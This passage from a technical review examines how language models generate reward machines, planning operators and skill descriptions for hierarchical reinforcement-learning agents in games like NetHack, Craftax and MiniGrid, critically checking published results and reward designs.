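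In "Discovery Hunger", an operator for eating would require the player to be in the Mines and hungry. A plan to enter the Mines and then immediately eat would fail the check, because no earlier step has made the player hungry. Instead of writing the plan itself, the language model can translate the task from English into PDDL and leave the search to a conventional planner, an approach that Klissarov and colleagues consider promising.

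The check depends on the operators being correct. If the Discoverer's operator wrongly lists "has eaten" among its effects, the faulty plan passes and the original error returns. A basic plan is also a fixed list, so it cannot include an instruction like "keep fighting until you have defeated 25 monsters" or a response to a failed skill. The system can replan after every skill, but then it needs accurate facts about the current state each time.

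### Reward machines

A reward machine can express branches and some loops. It is a finite automaton, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, and it gives the agent a reward when it makes certain moves. Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write these machines from a description of the task and an image. The one for DoorKey has four states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
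|---|---|---|---|
| u0: needs the key | has the key | u1 | 0.2 |
| u1: needs to open the door | door is open | u2 | 0.3 |
| u1: needs to open the door | no longer has the key | u0 | −0.2 |
| u2: needs to reach the goal | at the goal | u3 | 1.0 |

If none of the listed events happens, the machine stays in its current state and adds no reward. GPT-4o also writes a short instruction for each state and a Python function to detect each event. The machine gives a single policy a numerical encoding of the current state's instruction, which indicates the stage reached, instead of calling separate skills as sequencing code does. Similar instructions have similar encodings, so learning to pick up a blue key can help the policy pick up a red one.

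One model writes each machine and another reviews it over several rounds, sometimes with human help. The reviewer is prompted to look for unreachable states, unintended loops and missing penalties for lost progress. Three rounds were enough for DoorKey without human help, but on another MiniGrid task a person had to point out that the agent might drop the key. The first machine for KeyCorridor gave too few rewards. On the robot tasks, a person had to rescale the rewards because the agent would grasp an object without moving it.

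On three hard MiniGrid tasks, including KeyCorridor, the agent with a reward machine got nearly perfect scores over three seeds, while the other methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, PPO with a reward machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while PPO alone made minimal progress. These results show that reward machines are much better than a sparse reward, but the experiments did not compare them with hand-written reward shaping.

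Because a reward machine is a finite list of rules, a script can check it for mistakes. Castanyer and colleagues argue that a machine preserves the best policy of the original task if no loop has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. In the DoorKey machine, the rewards for picking up the key and dropping it again add up to zero. With discounting, the gain counts slightly more than the later loss, but the agent still never earns more by repeating the loop than by keeping the key.

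Castanyer and colleagues report that all their machines satisfy the conditions, but the published machine for the robot tasks does not. It gives 0.20 for getting near the object and 0.40 for grasping it, and takes away 0.40 for dropping it. Dropping the object also returns the machine to its first state, so the agent can earn the 0.20 for being near it again. Each loop therefore adds

0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = +0.20

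If a loop takes ten steps and γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth roughly 0.20 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 2.1. Finishing the task earns at most 2.9 from the machine, plus the environment's own reward. An agent could get stuck in the loop even though it may not be the best policy. Castanyer and colleagues do not report that any agent did.

The published machine for the Minecraft-like task has simpler errors. It moves to a state, u4, that is missing from its list of states, and three of its four rewards are assigned to transitions that don't exist. As printed, it would reward the agent only for collecting wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the machine used in the experiment probably differed from the printed one. A few lines of code could have caught both errors.

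The functions that detect events are ordinary Python, and checking the machine's structure does not test them. In one MiniGrid task, the function for entering the goal room only tests whether the agent's column number is below 5, a test labeled an "example check" in a code comment. The function would give wrong results in a different layout. To measure such errors on a larger scale, Castanyer and colleagues had several open models write machines for 1,000 tasks and another language model judge them. Larger models produced correct machines and event functions more often, in line with MaestroMotif's results. The judge was a Qwen model, as was one of the strongest models it judged, which may have influenced the scores.

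Reward machines are poor at counting. To track 0 to 20 gold pieces and 0 to 25 monsters in "Golden Exit", a machine would need 21 × 26 = 546 states, whereas a program needs two variables. The designer can move the counting into an event function such as "has defeated 25 monsters", but then the structural check no longer covers the counting. A machine with a finite number of states cannot keep a count that has no upper limit.

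A reward machine for "Discovery Hunger", on the other hand, would need only a few states, and one of ARM-FM's rules would have prevented the faulty line. ARM-FM's prompt requires every event to be a test of the environment's state and forbids using the agent's actions as events, so choosing the Discoverer could not have counted as having eaten.

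## Training skills inside generated control code

The initiation functions, termination functions and sequencing code run while the skills train, and together they determine which states each skill can practise in. A mistake in this code therefore corrupts the training data, and its effects stay in the skill even if someone corrects the code later.

MaestroMotif's training program sends the player back up at a maximum depth. If that depth is level 5, as in the published test trace, the skills are trained on level 6 only by accident, such as when the player falls through a trapdoor. But the Delphi can be as deep as level 9, so a test task may need the Descender skill on levels where it has had almost no training.

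### Training skills together or apart

A designer could avoid this dependence by training each skill in its own episodes. But Klissarov and colleagues explain that when one skill can reach its goal only after another has reached its own, the later skill has to learn to reach both goals if they train separately. For example, every game starts on level 1, so an Ascender that trains alone must learn to go down before it can get any reward for going up.

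When each skill trained in separate episodes, most skills failed to maximise their own rewards, and the agent's performance on the test tasks dropped significantly. When the training program alternated the skills within an episode, the simpler skills improved first and the more demanding ones followed, although nobody had programmed this order. For example, the Merchant can start only when there is a shopkeeper, and an untrained agent rarely reaches one. As the Discoverer and the Descender improve, the agent finds more shops and the Merchant gets more practice.

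The isolated skills had to begin every game at the start of the dungeon, and better starting states might have helped them, so the comparison doesn't show that skills must always train together. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, note that separate training has worked well in robotics but needs sufficiently varied starting states. In a game like NetHack, an agent may be able to reach those states only by using its other skills.

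### One network or several

MaestroMotif uses one neural network for all five skills. Along with the game screen, the network receives a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position of the active skill and 0 everywhere else. Performance collapsed when Klissarov and colleagues tried a common alternative, in which the skills share most of a network but each has its own output layer, or head.

MaestroMotif suggests that the design with a separate head for each skill failed because of gradient interference, where an update that improves one skill changes shared weights in a way that harms another. The Discoverer ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper, so it had far more influence on those weights. The paper does not test this explanation, which seems incomplete because the single network that worked shares even more weights. The Worshipper's head may also have had too little practice,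 since a head learns only while its own skill is running. In the single network, the Worshipper can build on the walking and fighting that the Discoverer has already learned.

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on Craftax. In this system, GPT-5 describes each skill as an operator and writes its reward code and termination function. A planner orders the skills, and PPO trains them one after another. The best networks shared one or two layers across skills and had separate remaining layers for each skill. They succeeded at killing eight orcs about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for both fully separate networks and one fully shared network.

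The training schedule may explain why separate layers helped in SCALAR but failed in MaestroMotif. SCALAR concentrates on one new skill at a time, so that skill's layers get plenty of updates. MaestroMotif trains all the skills at once, and the rare ones get few updates.

A single network also lets the graphics card process several skills in one batch. Henaff and colleagues use a one-hot vector for this reason and reach 43,000 steps per second in NetHack, compared with 50,000 for an agent without a hierarchy. The fastest of four earlier hierarchical programs ran at 1,200 steps per second.

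### Rewards beyond the end of a skill

When a skill stops after K steps, the training algorithm must put a value on the state s′ where it leaves the agent. The skill's return is then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹rₖ + γᴷB(s′)

where rₖ is the reward on the last step and B is the value of the final state. There are several choices for B:

| B(s′) | What the skill learns to care about |
|---|---|
| Zero | Only what happens before it stops |
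| Its own estimated value | What it could still earn if it carried on |
| The estimated value of what runs next | Whether it leaves the agent in a good position |

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* treats this value as a separate part of a task's definition. The designer can set it to zero or to the value at the level above.

SCALAR lets rewards from later skills count. PPO adjusts each action according to its advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected:

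Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V is the estimated value of a state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly later terms fade. SCALAR continues this sum past the end of a skill into the next one. With its settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, a term ten steps later has about 10% of the first term's weight, so much of the next skill's influence on the previous one must come through V. If the next skill usually fails when the agent is nearly dead, its learned value estimate for that state is low, and this estimate enters δ as soon as the previous skill ends.

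Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of a skill for collecting iron. The symbolic state records that the agent has iron, but the skill's success test doesn't check the agent's health. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent can rush to the iron in 10 steps and end up nearly dead beside a monster, or take a safe route of 20 steps. Each skill earns a reward of 1 for success. The next skill takes 20 steps and works 90% of the time for a healthy agent, but only 30% of the time for a nearly dead one.

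| Route | Value of the iron | Value of the next skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.914 | 0.224 | 1.138 |
| Safe | 0.826 | 0.608 | 1.434 |

A skill for collecting iron learns to rush if its return ends once the agent has the iron. When the return also includes rewards from the skills that follow, a safer route earns a higher return, and the skill is discouraged from wasting wood that a later skill needs.

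*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) had already addressed this problem by training a network to recognise the states in which the next skill can start, then fine-tuning the earlier skill to finish close to them.

Henaff and colleagues instead used each skill's own estimated value in its learning target, so the target doesn't shift when another skill changes. The other skills still affect where the skill starts. They tested this in a room full of zombies with a safe temple next to them. One skill earned reward for score and the other for gaining health, and a learned controller chose between them to maximise the score. The other methods stalled at about five kills, but their agent kept improving.

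The fighting skill in that system does not need to save health for later, because the controller can learn when to retreat. In MaestroMotif and SCALAR, a program or plan fixes the order of the skills instead, so the agent retreats only if the program or plan includes a retreat or a skill has learned to be careful. Returns that cross skill boundaries should therefore matter more in these systems, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not test SCALAR without these returns, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

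Later rewards can change an earlier skill only if that skill is still being updated. SCALAR therefore updates every skill that ran in an episode, including those that have finished their own training. Zabounidis and colleagues report that without these updates, earlier skills get worse during later training. One likely cause is that the shared layer keeps changing.

Continued updates can also make training unstable, because calling the same skill may have a different result after the skill is updated. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, where skills can call other skills, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) address this by excluding an episode from a skill's training data if the skill called another that had little training and a low success rate. Without this filter, the agent generally mastered fewer skills or needed more data, except in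 the game Private Eye, where the filter made no significant difference.

### Rewards for the current subgoal

With SKILL-LR (*Skill-Latent Rewards*, November 2026), Shoaeinaeini and Harrison divide the credit for a long task differently. They have a language model split the task into subgoals and propose several reward functions that depend on the current subgoal. They check these candidates in the environment, then have the model choose the best one. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, identifies the current subgoal from the screen.

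A recurrent network called an LSTM then reads the scored steps of an episode and predicts its total return. The reward for each step is the change in this prediction:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ₊₁) − F(zₜ)

Here zₜ contains the language model's scoring of step t and F is the LSTM's prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the agent picks up the key, the reward for that step is 0.3. The intermediate predictions cancel in the sum, as they do in potential-based shaping with γ = 1, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by moving back and forth between two predictions. This protection depends on the LSTM, which can predict badly.

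On DoorKey, the agent learned faster with three subgoals (get the key, open the door, reach the goal) than with five that also included walking to the key and to the door. To train CLIP, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison wrote rules that used the symbolic state to label each screen with a subgoal. After 30 small updates, CLIP's accuracy on the training data rose from 80.9% to 100%. The rules contained an error. If the agent dropped the key after opening the door, they assigned getting the key as the subgoal again. The researchers report that CLIP correctly chose reaching the goal in this case.

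The experiments compared SKILL-LR with four other methods, all trained with PPO. The first used only the environment's sparse reward. The second, RUDDER, redistributed the return using raw states and actions, and the third, LaRe, added a language model's scoring. The fourth was a version of SKILL-LR that scored progress on the whole task without subgoals.

| | DoorKey 8×8 | Unlock-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|
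| Task | One key and one door | Two keys and two doors in sequence |
| Seeds | 4 | 3 |
| SKILL-LR | Fastest, near-optimal within a few hundred thousand steps | Trained on all 3 seeds, best result |
| PPO with sparse reward | Slowest, but sometimes finished about 5% higher | Trained on all 3 seeds, much slower |
| LaRe | Slower and less stable | Trained on 1 seed |
| Version without subgoals | Slower and less stable | Trained on 1 seed |
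| RUDDER | Slower, strong final result | Failed on all seeds |

The DoorKey result is evidence of a gain in speed but not in final performance. The Unlock-to-Unlock result is harder to interpret. Its failed runs broke down because the LSTMs produced invalid numbers, and those failures are better evidence about numerical stability than about the value of subgoals. The researchers also disabled the drop action in this task, so the agent could carry both keys and could not lose one.

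Their theoretical argument for more stable training also has a weakness, because it assumes that the returns from different subgoals are almost uncorrelated. In DoorKey, an agent that never gets the key can't open the door either, so these returns should be positively correlated.

### How failures multiply

A chain of well-trained skills can still be unreliable. If ten independent skills each succeed 90% of the time, all ten succeed in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). The later skills also get less practice, because the agent often fails before reaching them.

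| Success rate of each skill | Tenth skill gets to start | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.002% | 0.0006% |
| 80% | 13% | 11% |
| 90% | 39% | 35% |
| 98% | 83% | 82% |

Wang (2026) points out in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* that multiplying the skills' success rates works for dependent skills too, as long as each rate counts only attempts in which all the earlier skills succeeded. A rate from separate tests can be misleading if those tests began in easier states.

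Wang had GPT models revise a simulated robot's skills for 123 rounds. The main task was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps, and the robot never completed it. Almost all the accepted changes were to perception, the first step. The later skills rarely ran, so they rarely improved. This was a single long experiment, and the skills were programs that weren't trained with reinforcement learning. But a learned skill also gets too little practice when it comes late in a chain.

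### Starting from saved states

SCALAR reduces this shortage with Frontier Checkpointing. During training, it saves the full game state when the new skill's preconditions first hold. Each later episode has a set probability, normally 90%, of starting from that state and skipping the earlier skills.

The table shows success rates after a billion steps, averaged over five seeds. The last column gives the best result for each task among the other methods, which are six versions of standard reinforcement learning. The Gnomish Mines are a dungeon floor in Craftax, named after a dungeon branch in NetHack.

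| Task | SCALAR without saved states | SCALAR with saved states | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a diamond (Craftax-Classic) | 88.2% | 88.2% | 46.9% |
| Eat a plant (Craftax-Classic) | 90.7% | 91.7% | 55.3% |
| Enter the dungeon | 58.9% | 58.4% | 96.5% |
| Unlock the ladder to the Mines | 11.5% | 35.0% | 1.9% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 1.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

Starting episodes from saved states made almost no difference on the first three tasks, where the agent reaches the final skill quickly enough to practise it anyway. To get into the Mines, however, the agent has to find the dungeon, which takes about 500 steps, and then kill eight orcs. Without saved states, the last two skills got almost none of the training steps. When at least 90% of episodes started from a saved state, over 60% of the steps went to the skill in training.

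When the probability of using a saved state was 99.9%, success was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in training than in testing. At lower probabilities, the gap stayed below two points. The agent had probably memorised the layout of the saved world, although Zabounidis and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

The method also interferes with SCALAR's other training rules. An episode that starts from a saved state doesn't run the earlier skills, so it provides no updates for them and no feedback from the next skill's outcome. At the normal setting, only about one episode in ten can be used to train them. A wrong precondition is also more harmful, because most episodes then start from a state in which the skill isn't ready to run.

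Finally, the environment must save and restore its state, which a physical robot's surroundings cannot do. Without saved states, a version of SCALAR with a memory of past observations reached the Mines 8.2% of the time, so memory may partly substitute for them. But that version never ate a plant, and the researchers don't know why.

### When a skill is good enough to move on

SCALAR starts training the next skill once the current one succeeds 30% of the time. The earlier skills must have improved a great deal after training moved on, because the agent collects a diamond in 88.2% of attempts. GPT-5's first plan for collecting a diamond had eight usable skills. If the agent needed each of them once, that rate would require an average success rate of about 98% per skill, while skills that stayed at 30% would produce a diamond in about 0.007% of attempts. One list of settings in the paper gives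 the threshold as 80%, but even that would yield only 17% over eight skills.

A low threshold can work because training on the next skill can start after only a few successful attempts at the earlier ones. If three earlier skills each succeed 30% of the time, about 2.7% of attempts reach the fourth. SCALAR runs 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, so about 28 would reach the fourth skill, and one is enough to save a state.

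Zabounidis and colleagues tested thresholds from 10% to 50%. The threshold had little effect on final results for collecting a diamond, entering the dungeon or entering the Mines. For killing eight orcs, success was about 30% with the highest threshold and 15% to 20% with the lowest. They attribute this difference to the extra practice an agent gets in the earlier skills with a higher threshold, which lets it reach the orcs in better health and a better position.

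More practice doesn't help with behaviour that the plan leaves out. SCALAR entered the dungeon in 58.4% of episodes, compared with 87% to 97% for most of the other methods. Those methods earned reward for every achievement in the game, including killing zombies and skeletons, and learned to fight in the process. SCALAR's plan did not require fighting before the dungeon, so its agent arrived there with little experience of combat.

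## Correcting wrong skill descriptions from training runs

More practice doesn't help if the description of a skill is wrong. Suppose a language model writes that a pickaxe takes two pieces of iron, but the game requires three. The planner sends the agent to the crafting table with two, and crafting fails almost every time, however good the policy is.

SCALAR (March 2026) treats each generated description as a hypothesis and uses training runs to correct it.

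### From a game manual to an operator

GPT-5 writes SCALAR's operators in three rounds of prompts. It reads a tutorial for the game and lists skills with what each one provides, such as wood or a tool. It then works out what each skill requires and what it uses up, and finally it writes the code. Zabounidis and colleagues give this example:

| Part of the operator | Make an iron pickaxe |
|---|---|
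| Must hold before | A table and a furnace are in place; the agent has a stone pickaxe and at least 2 wood, 1 iron and 1 coal |
| Uses up | 1 wood, 1 iron, 1 coal |
| Makes true | The agent has an iron pickaxe |

The operator requires more wood than it consumes. The prompt allows this because requirements can include tools and spare materials as well as what the skill consumes.

A filter removes operators that the agent could never start by combining accepted skills, or whose effects existing skills already provide. A planner then orders the remaining skills by working backwards from the goal. To make a stone pickaxe, the agent collects 7 wood, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe and collects 3 stone. The table uses 4 wood, which leaves the 3 that the wooden pickaxe requires. Making the wooden pickaxe must use only 1 of those 3, because 2 are left for the stone pickaxe.

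Some effects, such as being near a table, end when the agent walks away. The planner therefore replaces the requirement for a nearby table with the materials needed to build a new one. If a table takes 4 wood, the planner treats a pickaxe that needs 2 wood and a nearby table as needing 6 wood.

The published code for the stone pickaxe tests the inventory and adds a small reward for approaching a table. A version for the iron pickaxe might look like this:

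```python
def must_stop_make_iron_pickaxe(s):
    return s.iron_pickaxe >= 1

def reward_make_iron_pickaxe(s_prev, s):
    made = s.iron_pickaxe - s_prev.iron_pickaxe
    closer = s_prev.steps_to_table - s.steps_to_table
    return made if made else 0.01 * closer
```

Neither function reads the amounts of wood, iron or coal. If the operator lists the wrong amounts, the code still runs and rewards the right result, so no test of the code will find the mistake.

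### Learning from the first successes

Trajectory analysis starts when training on a new skill produces its first successes. For ten successful runs, the system records the initial symbolic state, every later change and the final state. GPT-5 compares these records with the skill's operator and returns a corrected version. If the operator has changed, the system discards the partly trained policy and restarts training with the new operator. Restarting this early should waste less training than finding the error after other skills depend on this one.

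An overestimate is easy to spot. If the plan delivers three pieces of iron and the agent has two left after crafting, the pickaxe used one. Underestimates are harder, because the agent may make up the difference on the way. Zabounidis and colleagues describe a pickaxe that needs three pieces of iron when the plan delivers only two:

| Moment in a successful run | Iron in the inventory |
|---|---|
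| The skill starts | 2 |
| The agent mines a piece that happens to be nearby | 3 |
| The agent makes the pickaxe | 0 |

The start and end states alone suggest that two pieces of iron are enough. Collecting more successful runs doesn't solve the problem, because the agent succeeds only when it finds the missing third piece. If iron is nearby in 4% of episodes, all ten recorded runs come from that 4%, and their start and end states all point to the same wrong number. The full record shows that the agent had three pieces just before crafting.

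Under the prompt, GPT-5 should correct amounts that the record disproves but keep a requirement that a run did not visibly use. Tools get extra protection because items like pickaxes aren't used up, so comparing inventories can't show that the agent needed them. However, an unnecessary tool can stay in the plan because the planner supplies it every time, so the agent rarely gets a chance to succeed without it.

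The method needs only a few early successes. Each skill has a budget of 100 million steps. If an attempt takes 500 steps, that allows 200,000 attempts, so a skill that works once in 20,000 attempts would still succeed about ten times.

If a skill keeps failing, GPT-5 gets records of failed attempts and can add requirements. The paper gives three different triggers for this: no successes, a success rate below 2%, and a rate below the threshold for moving on to the next skill. Failed runs are also weaker evidence, because a record may show that the agent starved but not which preparation would have saved it.

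### How wrong the descriptions were

GPT-5 proposed 12 operators for collecting a diamond, and eight passed the filter. Trajectory analysis then led to three revisions of the descriptions. The table shows how much the agent had to collect before it tried to mine a diamond.

| Resource | GPT-5's estimate | After trajectory analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 19 | 9 |
| Stone | 11 | 5 |
| Iron | 3 | 1 |

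Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the high estimates to knowledge of Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron. Their prompt probably also contributed, because in it they requested recommended requirements as well as necessary ones, and consumption estimates "leaning slightly higher for a safe margin". A small margin on each skill adds up over a chain of eight skills.

Collecting the extra material left fewer training steps for the final skill. With corrected amounts, about 75% of the training steps went to the diamond skill, compared with about 50% without the corrections.

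A smaller model made more serious mistakes. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 predict what 75 Minecraft items require. It got the ingredients right for 23% of them, and both ingredients and amounts for 8%. For 57% of the items it left out something necessary, and for 57% it added something unnecessary, so many recipes had both faults. Eight percent of the items did not exist in the game, and another 23% depended on one that did not.

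OpenAI's Codex had done better on a longer list, predicting 55% of the recipes for 391 Minecraft items exactly right in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023). The paper's agent, DECKARD, trained a policy for each subgoal and corrected Codex's recipes as it obtained the items.

By comparison, GPT-5's errors on the diamond task were mild. It got the overall order right, from wood through tools to mining, and the revisions only had to correct amounts. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested SCALAR in a world where the model's basic assumptions are wrong.

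### What the corrections contributed

Zabounidis and colleagues first removed the saved states from SCALAR, then also removed trajectory analysis, so both columns of this table show results without saved states.

| Task | With trajectory analysis | Without trajectory analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a diamond | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Eat a plant | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Enter the dungeon | 58.9% | 22.9% |
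| Unlock the ladder to the Mines | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 1.3% | 0.0% |

For diamonds, trajectory analysis added 21 percentage points. For the Gnomish Mines, most of the drop from 9% to 0% had already happened when the saved states were removed, but the paper attributes all of it to the loss of trajectory analysis. Trajectory analysis might matter more when saved states are available, but the experiment did not test this.

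Even with uncorrected descriptions, SCALAR collected diamonds more often than the best ordinary agent, which succeeded 46.9% of the time. About half of SCALAR's lead on this task therefore came from trajectory analysis and half from the rest of the system. Overestimating a requirement still lets the agent succeed, since an agent that collects too much wood can still find a diamond. Underestimates do more damage, as Zabounidis and colleagues found when they raised the amount of iron in the recipe without correcting the operator. On the dungeon task, SCALAR with uncorrected descriptions did worse than the ordinary agents, which use no hierarchy and succeeded at least 77% of the time.

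The largest effect was on eating a plant. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent has to eat, drink and sleep in the meantime, which the game manual does not mention. Zabounidis and colleagues credit trajectory analysis with discovering these needs. But the prompt for failed runs forbids adding drinking or sleeping as earlier skills, because the planner would run each only once. It recommends adding useful items instead, such as a sword or stone. The revised plan can therefore equip the agent better, but the policy for eating the plant still has to learn to keep the agent alive.

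Another experiment suggests that uncorrected descriptions may be useless. In *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B list causes and effects in the game Crafter. It correctly linked trees to wood but wrongly linked them to stone. The system tests such links in a separate copy of the game. To test the link to wood, it places trees around the agent, has the agent chop one and checks whether the amount of wood changes. The language model then uses the corrected links to set goals for an agent that trains with reinforcement learning.

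After a million training steps, this agent scored 18.9 on a measure that combines its success rates on 22 achievements. Without the tests, it scored 14.67, slightly below the 15.6 of PPO without a language model. The PPO scores had a standard deviation of 1.66, so the untested links may not have done harm, but they didn't help. The tests can make a correct link look false if the agent hasn't learned a skill such as chopping trees. Chen and colleagues found that early in training the agent was too weak to correct the links reliably.

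### Correcting recipes by rule

The SCALAR experiments show that correcting the operators is useful, but not that a language model has to do it. A short script could also have read from the records that a pickaxe used one piece of iron. The Minecraft agent of Lee and colleagues, XENON, works this way. It doesn't train any policies, because an existing controller carries out each step of the plan and reports only success or failure. The corrections follow fixed rules:

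1. When the agent obtains an item for the first time, the system replaces the predicted recipe with what the agent actually used up.
2. When an attempt fails, the system tries other actions. It rules out mining, crafting or smelting for an item once that action has failed at least two more times than it has succeeded.
3. If it has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the recipe is wrong. It copies the ingredients of items with similar names that the agent has already obtained, and increases the amounts with each revision.
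4. After more than three revisions, it treats the item as possibly non-existent and removes it from the recipes of other items.

Lee and colleagues tested these rules in a text version of Minecraft where every valid action succeeds if the agent has the right materials. After 3,000 steps, XENON had learned the correct requirements for 97% of 67 items. When the language model revised the requirements instead, the figure was 57%, hardly better than the 53% without any revision. All three versions used XENON's rules for choosing actions.

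This doesn't contradict the results from SCALAR. The model in XENON was much smaller than GPT-5 and had to explain failures, whereas GPT-5 mostly saw detailed records of successes. A fair test would give both GPT-5 and a script the same SCALAR records. The script would probably do as well on materials that the agent uses up, while GPT-5 should do better on tools and other conditions that don't show up as changes in the inventory.

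Learning rules also depends on early successes. In the full game, with a less capable controller, XENON learned about 60% of the requirements but none of those for items made with redstone, a mineral found deep underground. The controller could not gather the materials XENON selected, so XENON had no successes with these items to learn from. When Lee and colleagues supplied the correct requirements, the same agent reached its redstone goals 75% of the time.

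Yao and colleagues derive each skill's conditions and effects from observed changes in the symbolic state, and use the language model only to name the skills. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model gave the same name to two skills that go from the right ladder to the middle one, one with the key and one without, so the agent could reuse a single policy. The language model can't introduce false conditions or effects, but the planner can't use a change until the agent has produced it by chance. A person also has to define the facts that make up the symbolic state, of which there were only five in this game.

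### Checks that need no training

Several methods from 2026 check operators or plans for errors without training a policy. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a system that writes operators in PDDL and checks each one for syntax errors and inconsistencies. It then runs conventional planners on the complete set and uses their feedback to make further corrections. The planner runs can expose an operator that makes the goal unreachable, but they would probably miss SCALAR's errors, because a planner can find a valid plan whether the operator for making a pickaxe requires one piece of iron or three.

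To correct an amount, a system needs evidence from the game. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows one way to supply such evidence. In one of its two set-ups, the language model gets the faulty operators along with test plans, some of which must work and others of which must fail at a particular step. A record of an agent that tried to craft without a furnace could serve as a plan that must fail. If the operators allow that step, a precondition is missing. The model can propose adding or removing a condition or an effect, but not changing an amount.

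*SAGE* (2026) corrects the plan and leaves the operators unchanged. A program of about 250 lines checks each step's preconditions before the agent acts. If something goes wrong during execution, the language model rewrites only the remaining steps for the current subgoal. When the experimenters deliberately caused failures, SAGE and the competing methods all recovered every time, but the competing methods needed 2.4 to 3.3 times as many calls to the language model. SAGE's check depends on the preconditions being correct.

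### Conditions that help but are not necessary

SCALAR's poor result on entering the dungeon shows a more basic limit of learning from successful runs. Some successful runs contain no combat, so trajectory analysis correctly treats combat as optional, even if combat practice would make success more likely. The system would have to compare success rates with and without that practice to discover the benefit, and no single run's record contains that comparison.

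Combat may not explain the whole gap, because the version of SCALAR with a memory entered the dungeon 85.2% of the time without any combat requirement. Memory isn't essential either, since an ordinary PPO agent without one succeeded 86.6% of the time.

CODE-SHARP's revision method could find helpful conditions of this kind. The lower a skill's success rate, the more often Bornemann and colleagues select it for revision. A language model proposes several changes, such as a new order of conditions, a different preparatory skill or an additional condition. The system tries each version in the game and keeps the one with the highest success rate. If requiring a sword before the dungeon raised the success rate, this search would keep the requirement even though some agents manage without a sword.

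These changes can be tested without retraining the policy, because it receives only the name of the active skill, not the conditions that led to it. The search is limited to skills the agent has already learned, and it doesn't explain why a change worked. SCALAR's analysis identifies a specific error from ten runs, so the two methods could complement each other.

Other errors cannot be corrected because SCALAR's operators cannot express the right answer. Every requirement must be something a known skill provides, and the requirements cannot contain "or". *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) allows alternatives. In its graph of subgoals for Crafter, either a wooden or a stone sword is enough to defeat a zombie. Separate language models propose, criticise and refine plans based on this graph, and the system adjusts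 the graph's weights according to how the agent performs. The preconditions come from the paper that introduced Crafter and from parts of the game's code.

SCALAR also runs its skills in a fixed order. The agent could look for the entrance to the Gnomish Mines while fighting the eight orcs, but the plan delays the search until the agent has fought them all. Trajectory analysis cannot correct this because it revises only what each skill needs and provides. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn to choose among skills whose order doesn't matter.

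## When the available skills do not fit the situation

Sequencing code can call only the skills it has. Suppose a ball lies in front of the locked door in DoorKey. The agent has the key, so the program calls `open_door`. That skill was never trained with a blocked door, and it runs until its time limit. The agent still has the key and the door is still locked, so the program calls `open_door` again, and repeats this until the episode ends. Primitive actions would solve the problem, but the program can't call them. The agent can carry only one object, so it would have to put down the key, move the ball and pick the key up again.

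Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in MaestroMotif and advise designers to choose skills with the agent's eventual behaviour in mind. But no designer can foresee everything in a game as varied as NetHack. One remedy is to give the agent primitive actions as well as skills, which worked in Sutton and colleagues' four-room grid. *Matching options to tasks using Option-Indexed Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests the same for agents that fetch their skills from a library, in case the fetched skills are insufficient.

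### What skills are worth in NetHack

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of this fallback. The researchers built CodeHack, a library of 78 NetHack skills such as `explore`, `fight_melee` and `leave_shop`. Each skill is a Python program that people designed and debugged, so the study measures the value of having skills rather than how well a language model writes them.

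In CodeHack, a language model reads a text description of the game and names the next action. A skill then runs until it finishes, the character loses health or a new enemy comes within reach. CodeHack has no initiation functions, so the model can call any skill at any time. If a skill cannot do anything, it returns without taking a step, and the model gets a message saying so.

The researchers tested 14 models with only primitive actions, with only skills, and with both. Each model played 64 games per condition, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of its cost. Their main measure, progression, uses records of human games to estimate a player's chance of winning from the dungeon level or experience level they have reached. A new character starts at 0% and a win counts as 100%.

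| Average over 14 models | Primitive actions | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Tokens per game | 6.7 million | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

Skills nearly tripled progression and cut calls to the language model to about a fifth. GPT-5 accounts for most of the average cost, at $50.41 per game with primitive actions and $6.44 with skills. Excluding GPT-5, the averages drop to about $0.80 and $0.14, still a saving of 83%.

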